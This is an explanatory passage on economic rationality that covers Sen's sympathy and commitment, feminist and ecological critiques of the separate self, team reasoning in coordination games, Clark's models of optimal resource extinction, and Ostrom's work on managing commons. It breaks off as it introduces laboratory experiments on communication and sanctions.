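Sen distinguished two ways other people enter a person's choices, sympathy and commitment. A person has sympathy when another's welfare directly affects her own. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains that she acts from commitment when she chooses something that leads to an outcome she does not subjectively prefer. In Sen's example, a person who feels sick when she hears that others are being tortured has sympathy. If she feels no worse off but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she has a commitment.

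Sen considered sympathy egoistic in an important sense, since a sympathetic person who relieves someone's pain also relieves her own. Commitment is harder for economists to accommodate. *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality* quotes Sen's remark that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". The committed person chooses an act that she believes will leave her worse off than another she could have chosen.

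Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, because he got it. Sen argues that if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, he lost nothing by the second boy's choice. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment.

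The philosopher and economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the example shows commitment, as Mark Peacock explains in a chapter on norms. The first boy may be following a rule of manners and resent the other for breaking it. To show that he acted against his preferences, we would have to know that he wanted the large apple more than he wanted to be polite.

In a 1985 article, Sen split the standard picture of self-interest into three assumptions:

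- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is her own welfare.
- Self-goal choice: each of her choices pursues her own goals.

A father who is happier when his daughter is warm violates the assumption of self-centred welfare, though he may still be pursuing only his own happiness. A person who keeps a costly promise to a stranger may violate the assumption of a self-welfare goal. *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality* adds that commitment violates self-goal choice, because people set aside their own goals to follow a rule they regard as inviolable. This is the most disputed part of Sen's view, since it implies that someone can act deliberately without pursuing any goal of her own.

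### One ranking with too many jobs

Suppose a retired engineer can spend Saturday fishing, watching his grandson play football, or attending a residents' meeting about flood defences. Fishing would best serve his narrow interest because it is the most comfortable option. Watching the match would be best for his welfare, which includes his pleasure in his grandson's happiness. But he chooses the meeting because he has promised to attend.

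He would be relieved if the meeting were cancelled, because he could watch the match without breaking his promise. An economist who saw only his choice would infer that the meeting had the highest utility for him. If she also took utility to measure welfare, she would wrongly conclude that cancelling the meeting would make him worse off.

Sen complained that economists expect a single ordering to represent a person's interests, his welfare, his idea of what he should do, and his actual choices. In the passage that gave the essay its title, quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". It is a mistake to assume that an ordering is right for all four purposes because it is transitive.

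In *Rational Fools*, Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. The engineer might rank the three Saturdays by comfort, by welfare and by duty, and also think it best to live by the duty ranking. He can wish that he enjoyed meetings more, much as Frankfurt's smoker wishes she did not want to smoke. A metaranking doesn't show whether he will live up to it, so it adds to what economists can describe without giving them a new way to predict what he will do.

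### The separative self

Feminist critics argued that the isolated agent reflects a particular ideal of a person. In *Feminist Critiques of the Separative Model of Self*, the sociologists England and Kilbourne (1990) said that neoclassical economics, the mainstream theory of maximizing individuals in markets, assumes a "separative" self, which has firm boundaries, is not influenced by other people, and feels little empathy for them. They found that four assumptions shared by most sociological versions of rational choice theory rest on this model rather than on a connected self.

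#### Selfishness

Selfishness is the most obvious case, since someone with no emotional ties has no reason to care about others. England's *The Separative Self* (1993) extended the criticism to what economists implicitly assume about families. Gary Becker's influential model had a household head who cares about the other members, so the family acts as if it had one utility function. England objected that economists exaggerate both how separate people are in markets and how generous they are at home. Men may show solidarity at work by keeping women out of a trade, and a husband may spend the family's money on himself.

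Evidence from Britain suggests that families do not all pool their income and maximize one utility function. In the late 1970s the government introduced cash payments to mothers in place of a child allowance that had mostly gone to fathers through their pay. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales (1997) found that spending on women's and children's clothing then rose relative to spending on men's. If every family had pooled its income and maximized one utility function, it should not have mattered which parent received the money.

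#### Comparing people's utilities

Neoclassical economists also assume that no one can compare one person's utility with another's. England and Kilbourne argue that this too presupposes a self without empathy. A mother with one warm coat and two children judges which child needs it more by imagining how cold each one feels.

Economists who refuse such comparisons can call a change an improvement only when it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Taking $100 from a millionaire to feed a hungry family fails that test because it makes the millionaire worse off. Refusing such comparisons also makes it hard to say that women as a group do worse than men.

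The mother's judgment shows that empathy gives people information about each other's welfare beyond what choices between gambles reveal. This does not refute von Neumann and Morgenstern, because their claim was only about what those choices reveal. Information from empathy can be wrong, especially when one person knows little about how another lives, but a rough comparison may be better than none when someone has to divide a coat or a budget.

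#### Fixed tastes

The third assumption England and Kilbourne criticize is that tastes come from outside the model and never change. Only a self that others cannot influence would keep the same tastes through a marriage, a religious upbringing or ten years in a job. George Stigler and Becker defended the assumption in 1977 by redescribing changes in taste. In their account, someone who comes to love opera has the same underlying tastes as before, but has built up a skill that makes each performance more enjoyable. This lets the past affect what people choose, but leaves out the possibility that a friend changed what the opera lover cares about, and not just how good she is at enjoying it. Later writers on relational autonomy examined how other people form a person's tastes.

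#### Rationality

The criticism of rationality is weaker if "rational" means coherent. A parent who gives up everything for her child can have complete and transitive preferences, and the axioms do not require her to reason without emotion. England and Kilbourne's argument is stronger against the wider ideal of a person whose reason is independent of her feelings and relationships. Economists often admire that ideal, but representation theorems do not assume it.

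An assumption can suit a masculine ideal and still be true, though the fit may explain why economists found the assumption natural and tested it so little. The evidence from the British allowance is more damaging to the model of the family, because it contradicts a definite prediction.

### Putting other people into a utility function

Economists can answer some of these criticisms by making one person's utility depend on what happens to another, since the axioms do not require self-interest. *Don't Explain* calls this the first line of defence for rational choice theory.

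The prisoner's dilemma shows how it works. Suppose its payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, otherwise 5 and 0) are dollars, and each player adds w times the other's payoff to her own:

U = own payoff + w × other player's payoff

Her utilities are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a defector, she does better by cooperating if 5w is more than 1 + w, so w must be above 1/4. Against a cooperator, she does better by cooperating if 3 + 3w is more than 5, so w must be above 2/3. Cooperation is therefore dominant once w reaches 2/3. Above that value, it is better whatever the other player does, and at exactly 2/3 it is better against a defector and equally good against a cooperator. A player who values the other's dollar at 70 cents or more of her own will always cooperate.

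With less concern for the other player, at w = 1/2, a player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. She gets 5 by defecting against a cooperator and 4.5 by cooperating, but 2.5 by cooperating with a defector and 1.5 by defecting. If both players are like this and neither chooses at random, every equilibrium has one player cooperating and the other defecting. The pair earns $5 in total, more than the $2 that two selfish players get, but all of it goes to the defector.

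The weight w requires both players' payoffs to be in a common unit. Dollars provide one, but utilities have no fixed scale. If the modeller doubled the other player's utilities, w would have to halve to describe the same degree of concern. The player therefore has to set an exchange rate between her own utility and the other's, which is a comparison between persons, even if it is only her own.

This defence handles sympathy well, but commitment is different because the committed player may feel no better when the other gains. Sen suggested that such players could act on an "as-if" ranking. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, reports Sen's point that players who cooperate by following a moral rule end up better off by their true preferences. Suppose each player cares only about her own dollars but behaves as though w were 1. Both then cooperate and get $3 each instead of $1. Each would still gain $2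 by breaking the rule while the other kept it, so the rule has to govern the choice itself, since a player who kept it only when it paid her would defect.

### A game with nothing to disagree about

Caring more about others does not help with a simpler problem. In the Hi-Lo game, two players choose Hi or Lo without communicating, and both want the same result:

| | Other chooses Hi | Other chooses Lo |
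|---|---|---|
| Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, even though Hi looks like the obvious choice. A player whose partner chooses Lo gets 1 by choosing Lo and nothing by choosing Hi, so neither player can gain by switching from Lo-Lo on their own. Concern for the partner increases the payoffs but leaves both equilibria in place. If each player gives the partner's payoff the same weight as their own (w = 1), each values Hi-Hi at 4, Lo-Lo at 2 and a mismatch at 0.

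A player should choose Hi if she thinks her partner will do so with a probability q above 1/3, since 2q is then greater than 1 − q. But she cannot get that estimate from the theory, because her partner should choose Hi only if he thinks she is likely enough to choose it, and his estimate depends on hers. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining strategic coordination*, note that people generally coordinate on the best outcome in games of common interest, although orthodox game theory gives them no reason to choose the strategies that lead to it.

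John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) dealt with this by adding a principle that players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. The principle gives the right answer here, but Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, call it arbitrary because nothing in classical game theory explains why a player should expect her partner to follow it.

### Team reasoning

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed in the 1990s that players solve Hi-Lo by team reasoning. A player who reasons this way asks "what should we do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the group, and does her part in it. The best of the four combinations in Hi-Lo is Hi-Hi, so she chooses Hi without first predicting what her partner will do.

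A player who merely shares the group's goal still cannot rule out Lo. She wants the pair to do as well as possible, but she asks what she should do given her partner's choice, and if her partner chooses Lo, her best choice is also Lo. Team reasoning therefore gives up the assumption that each player chooses as an individual. It also gives one account of how someone can depart from Sen's self-goal choice, which is that her act makes sense as part of what the group is doing.

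Bacharach and Sugden disagreed about when people should reason as members of a team. Bacharach thought that identifying with a group depends on how people see a situation. In his view, common interests can prompt people to identify with a group, but they do not choose to do so by calculation. In his theory, people who reason as a team also allow for the chance that some members will not. Sugden held that a person has reason to do her part only when she has some assurance that the others will do theirs. The philosopher Natalie Gold edited Bacharach's posthumous *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006) with Sugden, and the two later worked on the idea that people form collective intentions through team reasoning.

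The disagreement matters in the prisoner's dilemma with dollar payoffs. Suppose a team reasoner thinks her partner will probably defect, and the pair's aim is the largest total. On Bacharach's approach, she should still cooperate, because the pair would get $5 in total instead of $2, even though her partner would get all of it. On Sugden's, she has no reason to cooperate without better assurance that her partner will too. His condition protects her from exploitation, but it again makes her choice depend partly on what others will do, which team reasoning was supposed to avoid.

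### Testing for team reasoning

Choosing Hi does not prove that people reason as a team. A player who assumes that her partner picks at random expects 2 × 0.5 = 1 from Hi and only 0.5 from Lo, so she also chooses Hi. Cognitive hierarchy theory builds on this idea by assuming that some people choose without thinking strategically, either at random or by taking whatever stands out. Others choose the best reply to those people, and still others reason one more step ahead.

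Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested team reasoning against the version of this theory in which the least strategic players choose whatever stands out. They compared people's choices when trying to match a partner with guesses about what others would find salient. If people coordinate by predicting what catches others' attention, the two sets of answers should agree.

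In one game the options were Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, and players most often chose Ford. Team reasoning can explain this. Two players who follow the rule "choose a luxury car" still have three options and pick the same one with a probability of 1/3, while two who follow "choose the ordinary car" always match.

In another game, two players scored only if they chose the same option. Three options were worth 10 to each player and one was worth 9. Because nothing distinguished the 10s, two players who both aimed for a 10 would match a third of the time and average 3.33 each. If both chose the 9, they were sure to get 9 each, and this was the most common choice.

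One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. From these results and questionnaires, Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people reason differently in different contexts. Bardsley and Ule later pointed out that the games could not separate team reasoning from replies to random choice. A player who thinks of the options as "any 10" and "the 9", and expects her partner to pick between these two at random, will also choose the 9.

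Bardsley and Ule therefore used a game that Herbert Gintis had described in 2003. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount; otherwise, each loses the larger number. A team reasoner chooses 10, since 10-10 is the best result for both. A player who expects the other to choose at random should choose 2 or 3, which loses 5.2 on average. Choosing 10 would win 10 one time in ten and lose 10 the other nine, for an average loss of 8.

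Gintis had suggested that team reasoning would fail badly in this game. Bardsley and Ule had the same people play it twice, once with a partner whose number a computer chose at random and once with a partner who chose freely. The most common behavior fitted team reasoning rather than best replies to random choice, though the researchers could not explain all the variation between people. In a second experiment with harder calculations, a small share of the choices did look like replies to random play.

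These experiments make it hard to argue that individual best replies explain all coordination. But they only cover games in which both players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Team reasoning is easiest in such games, because neither player has to decide how much of her own interest to give up for the group.

### An agent that need not be a person

Don Ross offers a different defence of economics in *The Economic Agent* (2012). He argues that economists never needed the economic agent to be a whole person, so critics are wrong to attack it for not resembling one. Physicists can build theories about fields without being told to go back to describing rocks and tables, and he thinks economists are likewise entitled to an abstract agent if it helps them explain markets.

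Ross supports this partly with history. William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of neoclassical economics, modelled an agent who maximizes pleasure, but this agent represented only the side of a person concerned with "lower" material wants, which Jevons did not think people should put first. Samuelson later derived utility functions from observed demand and said he had no professional interest in the psychology behind them. The 1954 model of a whole economy by Arrow and Gérard Debreu required participants who rank every possible state of the world and never change their minds. If a set of preferences defines an agent, then a person whose tastes change becomes a different agent, which Ross considers an excellent reason not to equate agents with people. He admits that many economists went on picturing the agent as a human being, but claims that their work makes more sense without that picture.

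On this view, an agent is anything a modeller attaches a utility function to, such as a firm, a household, a country or a group of neurons. A starfish counts because it consistently pursues prey and flees predators, although it has no brain. Market predictions also do not always depend on how people think. Becker showed in 1962 that demand for a good can fall as its price rises simply because budgets limit what households can buy, and Gode and Sunder's random traders later produced orderly markets in a similar way.

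Ross considers one objection stronger than the rest. When a firm or household does not behave consistently, economists usually split it into smaller agents, such as managers and shareholders, or a husband and wife. This suggests that individuals were the real agents all along. Ross replies that this conclusion would follow only if economists treated models of individual people as more authoritative than other models that work equally well, and he does not think they do.

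#### Which criticisms this answers

Ross's defence succeeds against the complaint that the agent in a model of steel prices has no friends or duties. It also weakens the charge of selfishness. He maintains that few economists assume narrow selfishness except where an institution justifies it, and an agent that represents a competing firm needs no sympathy for its rivals. He partly agrees with England about families, since he thinks treating a couple as one consumer often leads to misguided welfare policy.

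A model with abstract agents can still make wrong predictions. If workers refuse a pay rise out of loyalty to colleagues who would lose their jobs, a model that leaves out loyalty will predict wages incorrectly, whether or not its agents are supposed to be people. Critics who make this point are asking for a better model, and Ross has no reason to object to that.

The defence fails where economists use preferences to judge welfare. Ross accepts that what most people care about is how well particular people feel their lives are going. He also concedes that if the agents in a general equilibrium model are not at least idealized people, it is unclear why anyone should care whether the result is efficient. An economist who recommends a policy because it satisfies preferences has to identify the agent with a person again, and so again faces Sen's question about whether one ranking can represent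 both choice and welfare, and England and Kilbourne's about comparing one person with another.

Hi-Lo remains a problem too. Ross's definition allows a modeller to treat the two players as one agent, as engineers sometimes do with a group of programs, and that agent would choose the best of the four combinations. But the players decide separately, so calling them one agent assumes the coordination that team reasoning is meant to explain.

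### Whether a commitment is a preference

In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), the philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees with much of Sen's criticism. He rejects revealed preference theory and accepts that preferences are complex, incomplete and dependent on context. But he thinks economists should keep one conception of preference and study the many factors that determine it, whereas Sen wanted them to recognize several conceptions. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, which takes into account everything the person considers relevant.

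On this account, the retired engineer prefers the meeting. His promise helps determine that preference, along with his comfort and his affection for his grandson. He does not choose against his preferences, so decision theory can represent his choice in the usual way.

A case from Sen's later work tests this proposal. A polite guest will not take the last apple from a bowl, so she takes nothing when there is one apple but takes one when there are two. No fixed ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" produces both choices. A defender of the single conception can say that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, and that she ranks the first below taking nothing and the second above it. This makes her choices coherent, but if the modeller may redescribe options after seeing what she does, no choice will ever count as incoherent. To make a prediction, he has to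 state the rule of politeness beforehand, and most of the explanation then comes from that rule. Hausman can accept this, since he wants economists to analyse what lies behind preferences.

However, a single conception of preference cannot both predict the engineer's choice and measure his welfare. If his preferences take account of his promises, satisfying them need not make him better off, so economists cannot infer his welfare from his choice. If economists define his preferences as what is best for him, the ranking measures his welfare but wrongly predicts that he will watch the match. Hausman's definition makes commitment compatible with coherence only by no longer treating preferences as the authority on a person's welfare. Sen and Hausman agree that economists therefore need evidence about people's welfare besides their choices.

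Team reasoning is harder to turn into a preference. Both players in Hi-Lo already prefer Hi-Hi to every other outcome, all things considered, so a fuller account of what they value changes nothing. A modeller could give each player a bonus of more than 1 for choosing Hi, which would make Hi dominant. But a player with that preference would choose Hi even if she knew her partner had already chosen Lo, and both would get nothing.

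## Dependence on natural systems and shared resources (from 1989)

England and Kilbourne objected to treating the self as sharply separate from other people. In *For the Common Good* (1989), the economist Herman Daly and the theologian John Cobb shared this objection and also objected to treating people as separate from the natural world. They proposed replacing the isolated agent with a "person-in-community", whose relations are part of who she is.

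In *Homo Economicus Versus Person-in-Community*, Daly later restated the idea as a difference between external and internal relations. A relation is external if someone would be the same person without it, like a traveller's relation to a shop she visits once, and internal if it helps make someone who they are. Daly could define himself only as someone's son, husband, father, friend or fellow citizen, and thought little of him would be left without these relations. He counted his relation to the air as internal too, because his lungs make him an air-breather just as having a sibling makes him a brother.

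Daly concluded that a person's welfare depends much more on the quality of such relationships than on the goods she buys. Economists therefore cannot estimate a community's welfare by adding up what its members gain from consumption. For example, when a factory closes and its workers find better-paid jobs in different cities, the sum includes their extra consumption but not the loss of their neighbours.

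This objection works better against a measure of welfare than against the axioms. A worker can rank a modest wage among friends above a higher wage among strangers and still have complete and transitive preferences. Internal relations are also not always good. Daly himself wrote that if advertisers convince a man that a brand of cigarettes is part of his identity, so much the worse for him. Daly therefore needs some other standard for telling which relations benefit a person.

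### Plumwood on mastery

The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood tried to explain why people accept that they need air and water but so often act as if they did not. According to Australian Book Review's *Rampaging Rationalism* (2003), she argued that Western thinkers since Plato have divided the world into opposed categories, such as reason and emotion, culture and nature, or masculine and feminine, and have regarded the first of each pair as superior.

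Plumwood called a person who identifies with the superior side the master. The master defines himself by what he is not, treats whatever falls on the other side as a means to his ends, and takes its contribution for granted. A husband who believes he built his career alone may forget who cooked his meals and raised his children. A mine owner may think of a river only as a drain for his waste, although his town drinks from it. Both men depend on what they look down on, and they could not admit this without giving up their picture of themselves as independent. In *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993), Plumwood argued that this "master" form of rationality has developed blind spots that may threaten human survival.

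Plumwood's book *Environmental Culture* (2002) added a political cause. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thought that some political systems let privileged elites stay remote from the social and ecological consequences of their decisions. For example, if a mine's directors live in another city, they may be the last to learn that the local water is polluted. Plumwood wrote that as a human-centred culture becomes more remote, "it loses the capacity to imagine or detect its danger" (quoted in GreenSpirit, 2012).

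Some supporters of deep ecology, a movement that began with the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess in the 1970s, encourage people to identify with nature so fully that defending a forest becomes a kind of self-defence. Plumwood rejected this in *Nature, Self, and Gender* (1991), arguing that a relational account of the self lets people respect nature, and stop treating it as an instrument, without denying that it is distinct from them. The abstract of the French version, *La nature, le moi et le genre*, adds that things close to us, such as our own trees and rivers, play a key role in how we acquire a moral life.

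The distinction matters when, for example, a river's annual spring floods sustain the wetlands beside it but also flood the cellars of people on its banks. If these people regard the river as part of themselves, they may assume that what suits them also suits the river. They can weigh the river's interests against their own only if they recognize that the two are separate. Merging with nature would also turn concern for the river into what Sen called sympathy, in which a person who helps another also helps herself.

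#### Formal theory or culture

According to the review in Australian Book Review, Plumwood's *Environmental Culture* criticises economic rationalism (an Australian name for free-market policy), the logic of globalisation, technoscience, liberal democracy, ecological planning and commodification. These are policies, institutions and habits of thought. The axioms of decision theory do not require anyone to treat nature only as a means. An agent who values a river for its own sake can include its survival among the consequences of her acts, and one who drinks from it can include clean water.

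The axioms do not prevent blind spots either. In simplifying his problem to one of Savage's small worlds, the mine owner might consider only two states, a high ore price and a low one, and leave out the possibility that his waste will poison the river. His preferences can still be coherent, so checking them against the axioms would not reveal the omission. Plumwood's argument gives a reason to expect powerful people to make this kind of omission when they assume that they are separate from their environment, but it does not refute the requirement of coherence.

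Her argument does not cover an agent who understands a natural system perfectly and destroys it anyway because that pays best.

### When it pays to use up a stock

The mathematician Colin Clark described such an agent in two articles in 1973. Suppose a sole owner has a stock of 1,000 units of fish that grows by 2% a year, and she can catch and sell each unit for $1 at no cost. If she catches only the growth, she earns $20 a year forever. At 5% interest, that income is worth $400, because $400 in the bank would also pay $20 a year. If she sells the whole stock instead, she has $1,000, which pays $50 a year. She therefore does best to sell everything, even if all her beliefs about the fish are correct.

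A stock of size S that grows at rate g is worth gS/i if the owner lives off the growth and the interest rate is i. It is worth S if she sells it, so selling is better whenever i is greater than g.

Real populations grow more slowly as they fill their habitat. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, give the standard formula for yearly growth:

F(x) = rx(1 − x/G)

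Here x is the size of the stock, r is its growth rate when it is very small, and G is the size at which it stops growing. If the cost of catching a fish does not depend on how many there are, the most profitable stock to keep, x\*, satisfies

r(1 − 2x\*/G) = δ

The left side is the extra growth that one more unit of stock produces each year, and δ is the interest rate. With r at 10% and δ at 5%, the owner keeps a stock of G/4. Growth is fastest at G/2, so she keeps half the stock that would give the largest sustainable catch. If δ is greater than r, no stock satisfies the equation and she catches everything.

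This result contradicted James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner, who had concluded in 1962 that a private owner, however impatient, would never let a stock fall below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. The result also makes private ownership a less reliable protection for a fishery. Munro and Sumaila recall that Clark's articles caused something of a sensation, but that economists tended to regard extinction as a theoretical curiosity.

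#### The conditions for extinction

Clark's result holds only if the last animal still sells for more than it costs to catch and the interest rate is high enough compared with the growth rate. His own test was stricter than comparing i with g. It required the interest rate to be more than twice r, because a fish left in the water benefits the owner in two ways. It breeds, which is worth at most r a year, and it makes the other fish easier to find. If profit per fish rises no faster than in proportion to the stock, the second benefit is also worth at most r, so an interest rate above 2r exceeds the two combined. The example passes this test too, since 5% is more than twice 2%.

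The first condition often fails. Suppose each fish sells for $1 and costs $100/x to catch when x fish are left. At 1,000 fish the cost is 10 cents, but at 100 fish it equals the $1 price, so the owner stops there. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, used this point against a model by Vernon Smith, the auction experimenter discussed earlier. Smith had concluded that extinction is optimal for any species that grows slowly enough. Sinn showed that this conclusion came from Smith's assumption that each additional fisherman makes the others less productive. If that assumption is dropped and costs rise without limit as fish become scarce, extinction is never optimal.

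Sinn gave two exceptions. Animals that gather in schools or herds, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may stay cheap to catch down to the last school. And if a species cannot recover once its population falls below, say, 150, it will die out even if the owner stops fishing at 100.

Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that the initial size of a stock can matter as much as the interest rate in determining whether its owner uses it up. Clark had assumed that profit rises in proportion to the catch. If each extra fish is instead worth less when the catch is large, an owner facing a high interest rate may keep a large stock but use up a small one. When a population needs a minimum size to survive, using up a stock just above that minimum can be optimal even at a low interest rate, because the stock would take so long to recover. A stock that many competing boats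 have nearly emptied may therefore still be at risk of extinction after it passes to a single owner.

Economists still disagree about how often these conditions hold. Quentin Grafton and colleagues argued in 2007 that, in real fisheries, the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch, even at high interest rates. Clark replied that whether extinction can be optimal depends on how much the catch grows when fishing effort and the stock both double. Extinction is never optimal if the catch more than doubles, but if it doubles or less, extinction is optimal at some combination of prices, costs and interest rates. Munro and Sumaila note that Grafton's own estimates for one fishery implied that the catch exactly doubles.

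### What economists reply

Many economists accept Clark's mathematics but object to the numbers the owner puts into it. The price of fish, for example, may leave out harm to other people. Suppose the 1,000 units are trees, and each standing tree also protects houses downstream from floods, a service worth 0.04 a year per tree. Together the trees produce 20 in timber and 40 in flood protection each year, which is worth 60/0.05 = 1,200 at 5% interest. Felling them brings in only 1,000. If the householders or the government pay the owner 0.04 a year for each standing tree, it will be in her own interest to keep the forest.

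The owner may also expect the price to change. Perrings and Kinzig (2018), in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*, apply a rule that Harold Hotelling published in 1931. An owner should keep a resource if its value in place will grow faster than the money she would get by selling it. For a living stock, that growth is the rise in its price plus the growth in its numbers. The owner in the example should wait if the price of fish will rise by more than 3% a year, because that rise plus the 2% growth in numbers would exceed the 5% interest rate. They point out that Clark's calculation for blue whales assumed no price rise large enough to make up for the whales' slow breeding.

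Ecological economists and others call forests, fisheries and soils natural capital, because they produce benefits over time as machines do. The shadow price of such an asset is what one more unit of it is worth to society, which may differ from its market price. In the forest example, the market price of a tree is 1 and its shadow price is 1.2, so clearing and selling all 1,000 trees brings in 1,000 but destroys natural capital worth 1,200. National income accounts record the sale as output and do not subtract the lost trees.

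The economist Partha Dasgupta made this argument on a global scale in *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), a review that the British Treasury commissioned. He reported estimates that produced capital per person doubled between 1992 and 2014 while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. He also insisted that economies are embedded in nature. His work shows that an economist can reject the idea that agents are separate from their environment and still keep most of the theory of choice.

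Economists can also argue for a lower interest rate. Munro and Sumaila think it reasonable to suppose that society discounts the future less than private owners do. At 1% interest, the 20 units of fish a year are worth 2,000, and society should keep the stock. But a private owner who can earn 5% elsewhere will still sell it unless a law stops her. Even at 1%, a species that grows by only 0.5% a year is worth more sold than kept, since 1,000 units would yield 5 a year, worth 500. For such species Munro and Sumaila rely on existence value, which is what people would give up to know that the species survives. Private owners have little reason to take it into account, because they cannot charge people for that knowledge.

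These replies show that liquidating a stock is often a mistake from society's point of view, but not that it always is. The calculations also treat the 5% return as fixed. That is reasonable for one owner, but if every owner of a forest or fishery liquidated it, the firms in which they invested the money would lack timber, fish and clean water, and might no longer pay 5%.

### Goods that people refuse to trade

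Some critics object to putting a price on nature at all. In *Economic rationality, ecological rationality and the orientation issue*, Lantremange argues that economists look for what makes things equivalent, while ecological thinkers look for what makes each thing particular. (Gigerenzer uses "ecological rationality" in a different sense.) A shipbuilder sees an oak as a number of planks that any other oak of the same size could supply, while someone who studies the forest sees that this oak shelters certain birds and shades a certain stream. Lantremange accepts that people who need wood have to ignore some of these differences. But he thinks they are in danger of forgetting that they chose to ignore them, and he suspects that the concepts of ecosystem services and carbon equivalents encourage this.

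A stricter critic would refuse to exchange some natural goods for any amount of money. This refusal conflicts with the continuity axiom. Consider three outcomes:

- A: the forest stands and she gets $1,000.
- B: the forest stands and she gets nothing.
- C: the forest is gone and she gets $1,000.

She prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that she prefer some gamble between A and C to B. In any gamble between A and C, she gets the $1,000 for certain and runs some risk of losing the forest. If she refuses every such gamble, even when the risk is one in a billion, she violates the axiom.

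She can still satisfy the other three axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) if she ranks gambles first by the chance that the forest survives and uses the average amount of money only to break ties. No single number can represent this ranking, because any ordinary utility for C, however low, would make a small enough risk worth taking for $1,000. She needs two numbers, one for the forest and one for money, with the first always taking priority.

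The problem with this position is that the second number hardly ever matters. She would have to spend everything she owns to reduce the risk to the forest from two in a billion to one in a billion. If she feels the same way about two forests and can protect only one, she has to compare them after all.

Many people who say that a forest is not for sale probably mean something weaker. They may mean that nothing could replace it, which is compatible with continuity as long as they would accept some tiny risk to it. A parent can consider an only child irreplaceable and still accept the small risk of driving him to school. Or they may be following a rule against deliberately felling the forest, which restricts what they do without ranking every outcome, as Sen thought commitments could. Others may be unable to compare the forest with money, in which case completeness fails instead of continuity.

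Conservation biologists have made the related claim that species have intrinsic value, regardless of their use to anyone. Perrings and Kinzig see practical difficulties in using a value independent of human preferences to guide human action. They suggest understanding intrinsic value as the value a species has through its place in the natural system, which economists could in principle estimate. This interpretation covers much of what biologists want to protect, but it does not capture what Plumwood meant by respect for nature, since no one would owe anything to a species with no important role.

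### When many people use one stock

Clark's owner at least keeps the fish she does not catch, but in open waters someone else may catch the fish that a fisher leaves. Such a fishery is a common-pool resource, meaning a stock that many people can draw on and that each withdrawal reduces.

In 1954 the economist Scott Gordon showed that when anyone may fish, boats keep arriving as long as there is profit to be made, so the stock falls until fishing only just pays. Suppose a bay can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish and fishing stops paying when only 200 tonnes are left. With the growth formula above, a sole owner who did not discount the future would keep 600 tonnes, because a denser stock makes fishing cheaper. Free entry reduces the stock to 200 tonnes and the profit to nothing. Anthony Scott noted in 1955 that a sole owner would do the same if she cared only about the current season, so competition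 makes even patient fishers act as if the future were worthless.

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which asks the reader to imagine a pasture open to all. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) explains that each herdsman has an incentive to add animals, but if they all do so they may ruin the pasture. Suppose there are ten herders, and each extra cow gains its owner 1 but loses the group 3 in grass. The owner's share of that loss is only 0.3, so she gains 0.7 whatever the others do. If all ten add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

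Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons brings ruin to everyone, and he saw private property or coercion as the alternatives. Besides the payoffs, he assumed that the herders decide separately and cannot change the rules.

#### Communities that manage a commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined whether real users are trapped in this way. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), from which *Reflections on the Commons* is a selection, she compared long-lasting institutions with failed ones. An institution here is a set of rules, roles and sanctions that structures how people deal with each other.

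In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than he could feed over the winter. The rule limited the herds without anyone having to calculate how much grass the mountain could provide, and neighbours could easily check that it was followed. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved one spot to the east every day until January, when they began to move back west. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, and a fisher who stayed too long would meet the person whose turn it was.

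Ostrom drew eight design principles from such cases. For example, successful communities tend to have clear boundaries around the resource and its users, and rules that suit local conditions. The people subject to the rules can usually help change them. Users also watch each other and punish a first offence lightly.

These studies refute the claim that common use always ends in ruin. They do not show how often communities succeed, because Ostrom did not choose her cases at random, and some of them were failures. Boundaries also exclude people, as Törbel's did outsiders without rights to its pasture. The arrangements she described worked among people who could recognize and monitor each other, which is much harder for users of the atmosphere. Hardin later said that he should have written about an *unmanaged* commons. That concession shifts the dispute to when users can manage a resource themselves.

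### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Field studies cannot easily separate the effects of communication, monitoring and sanctions. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, therefore tested communication alone, sanctions alone, and the two together.

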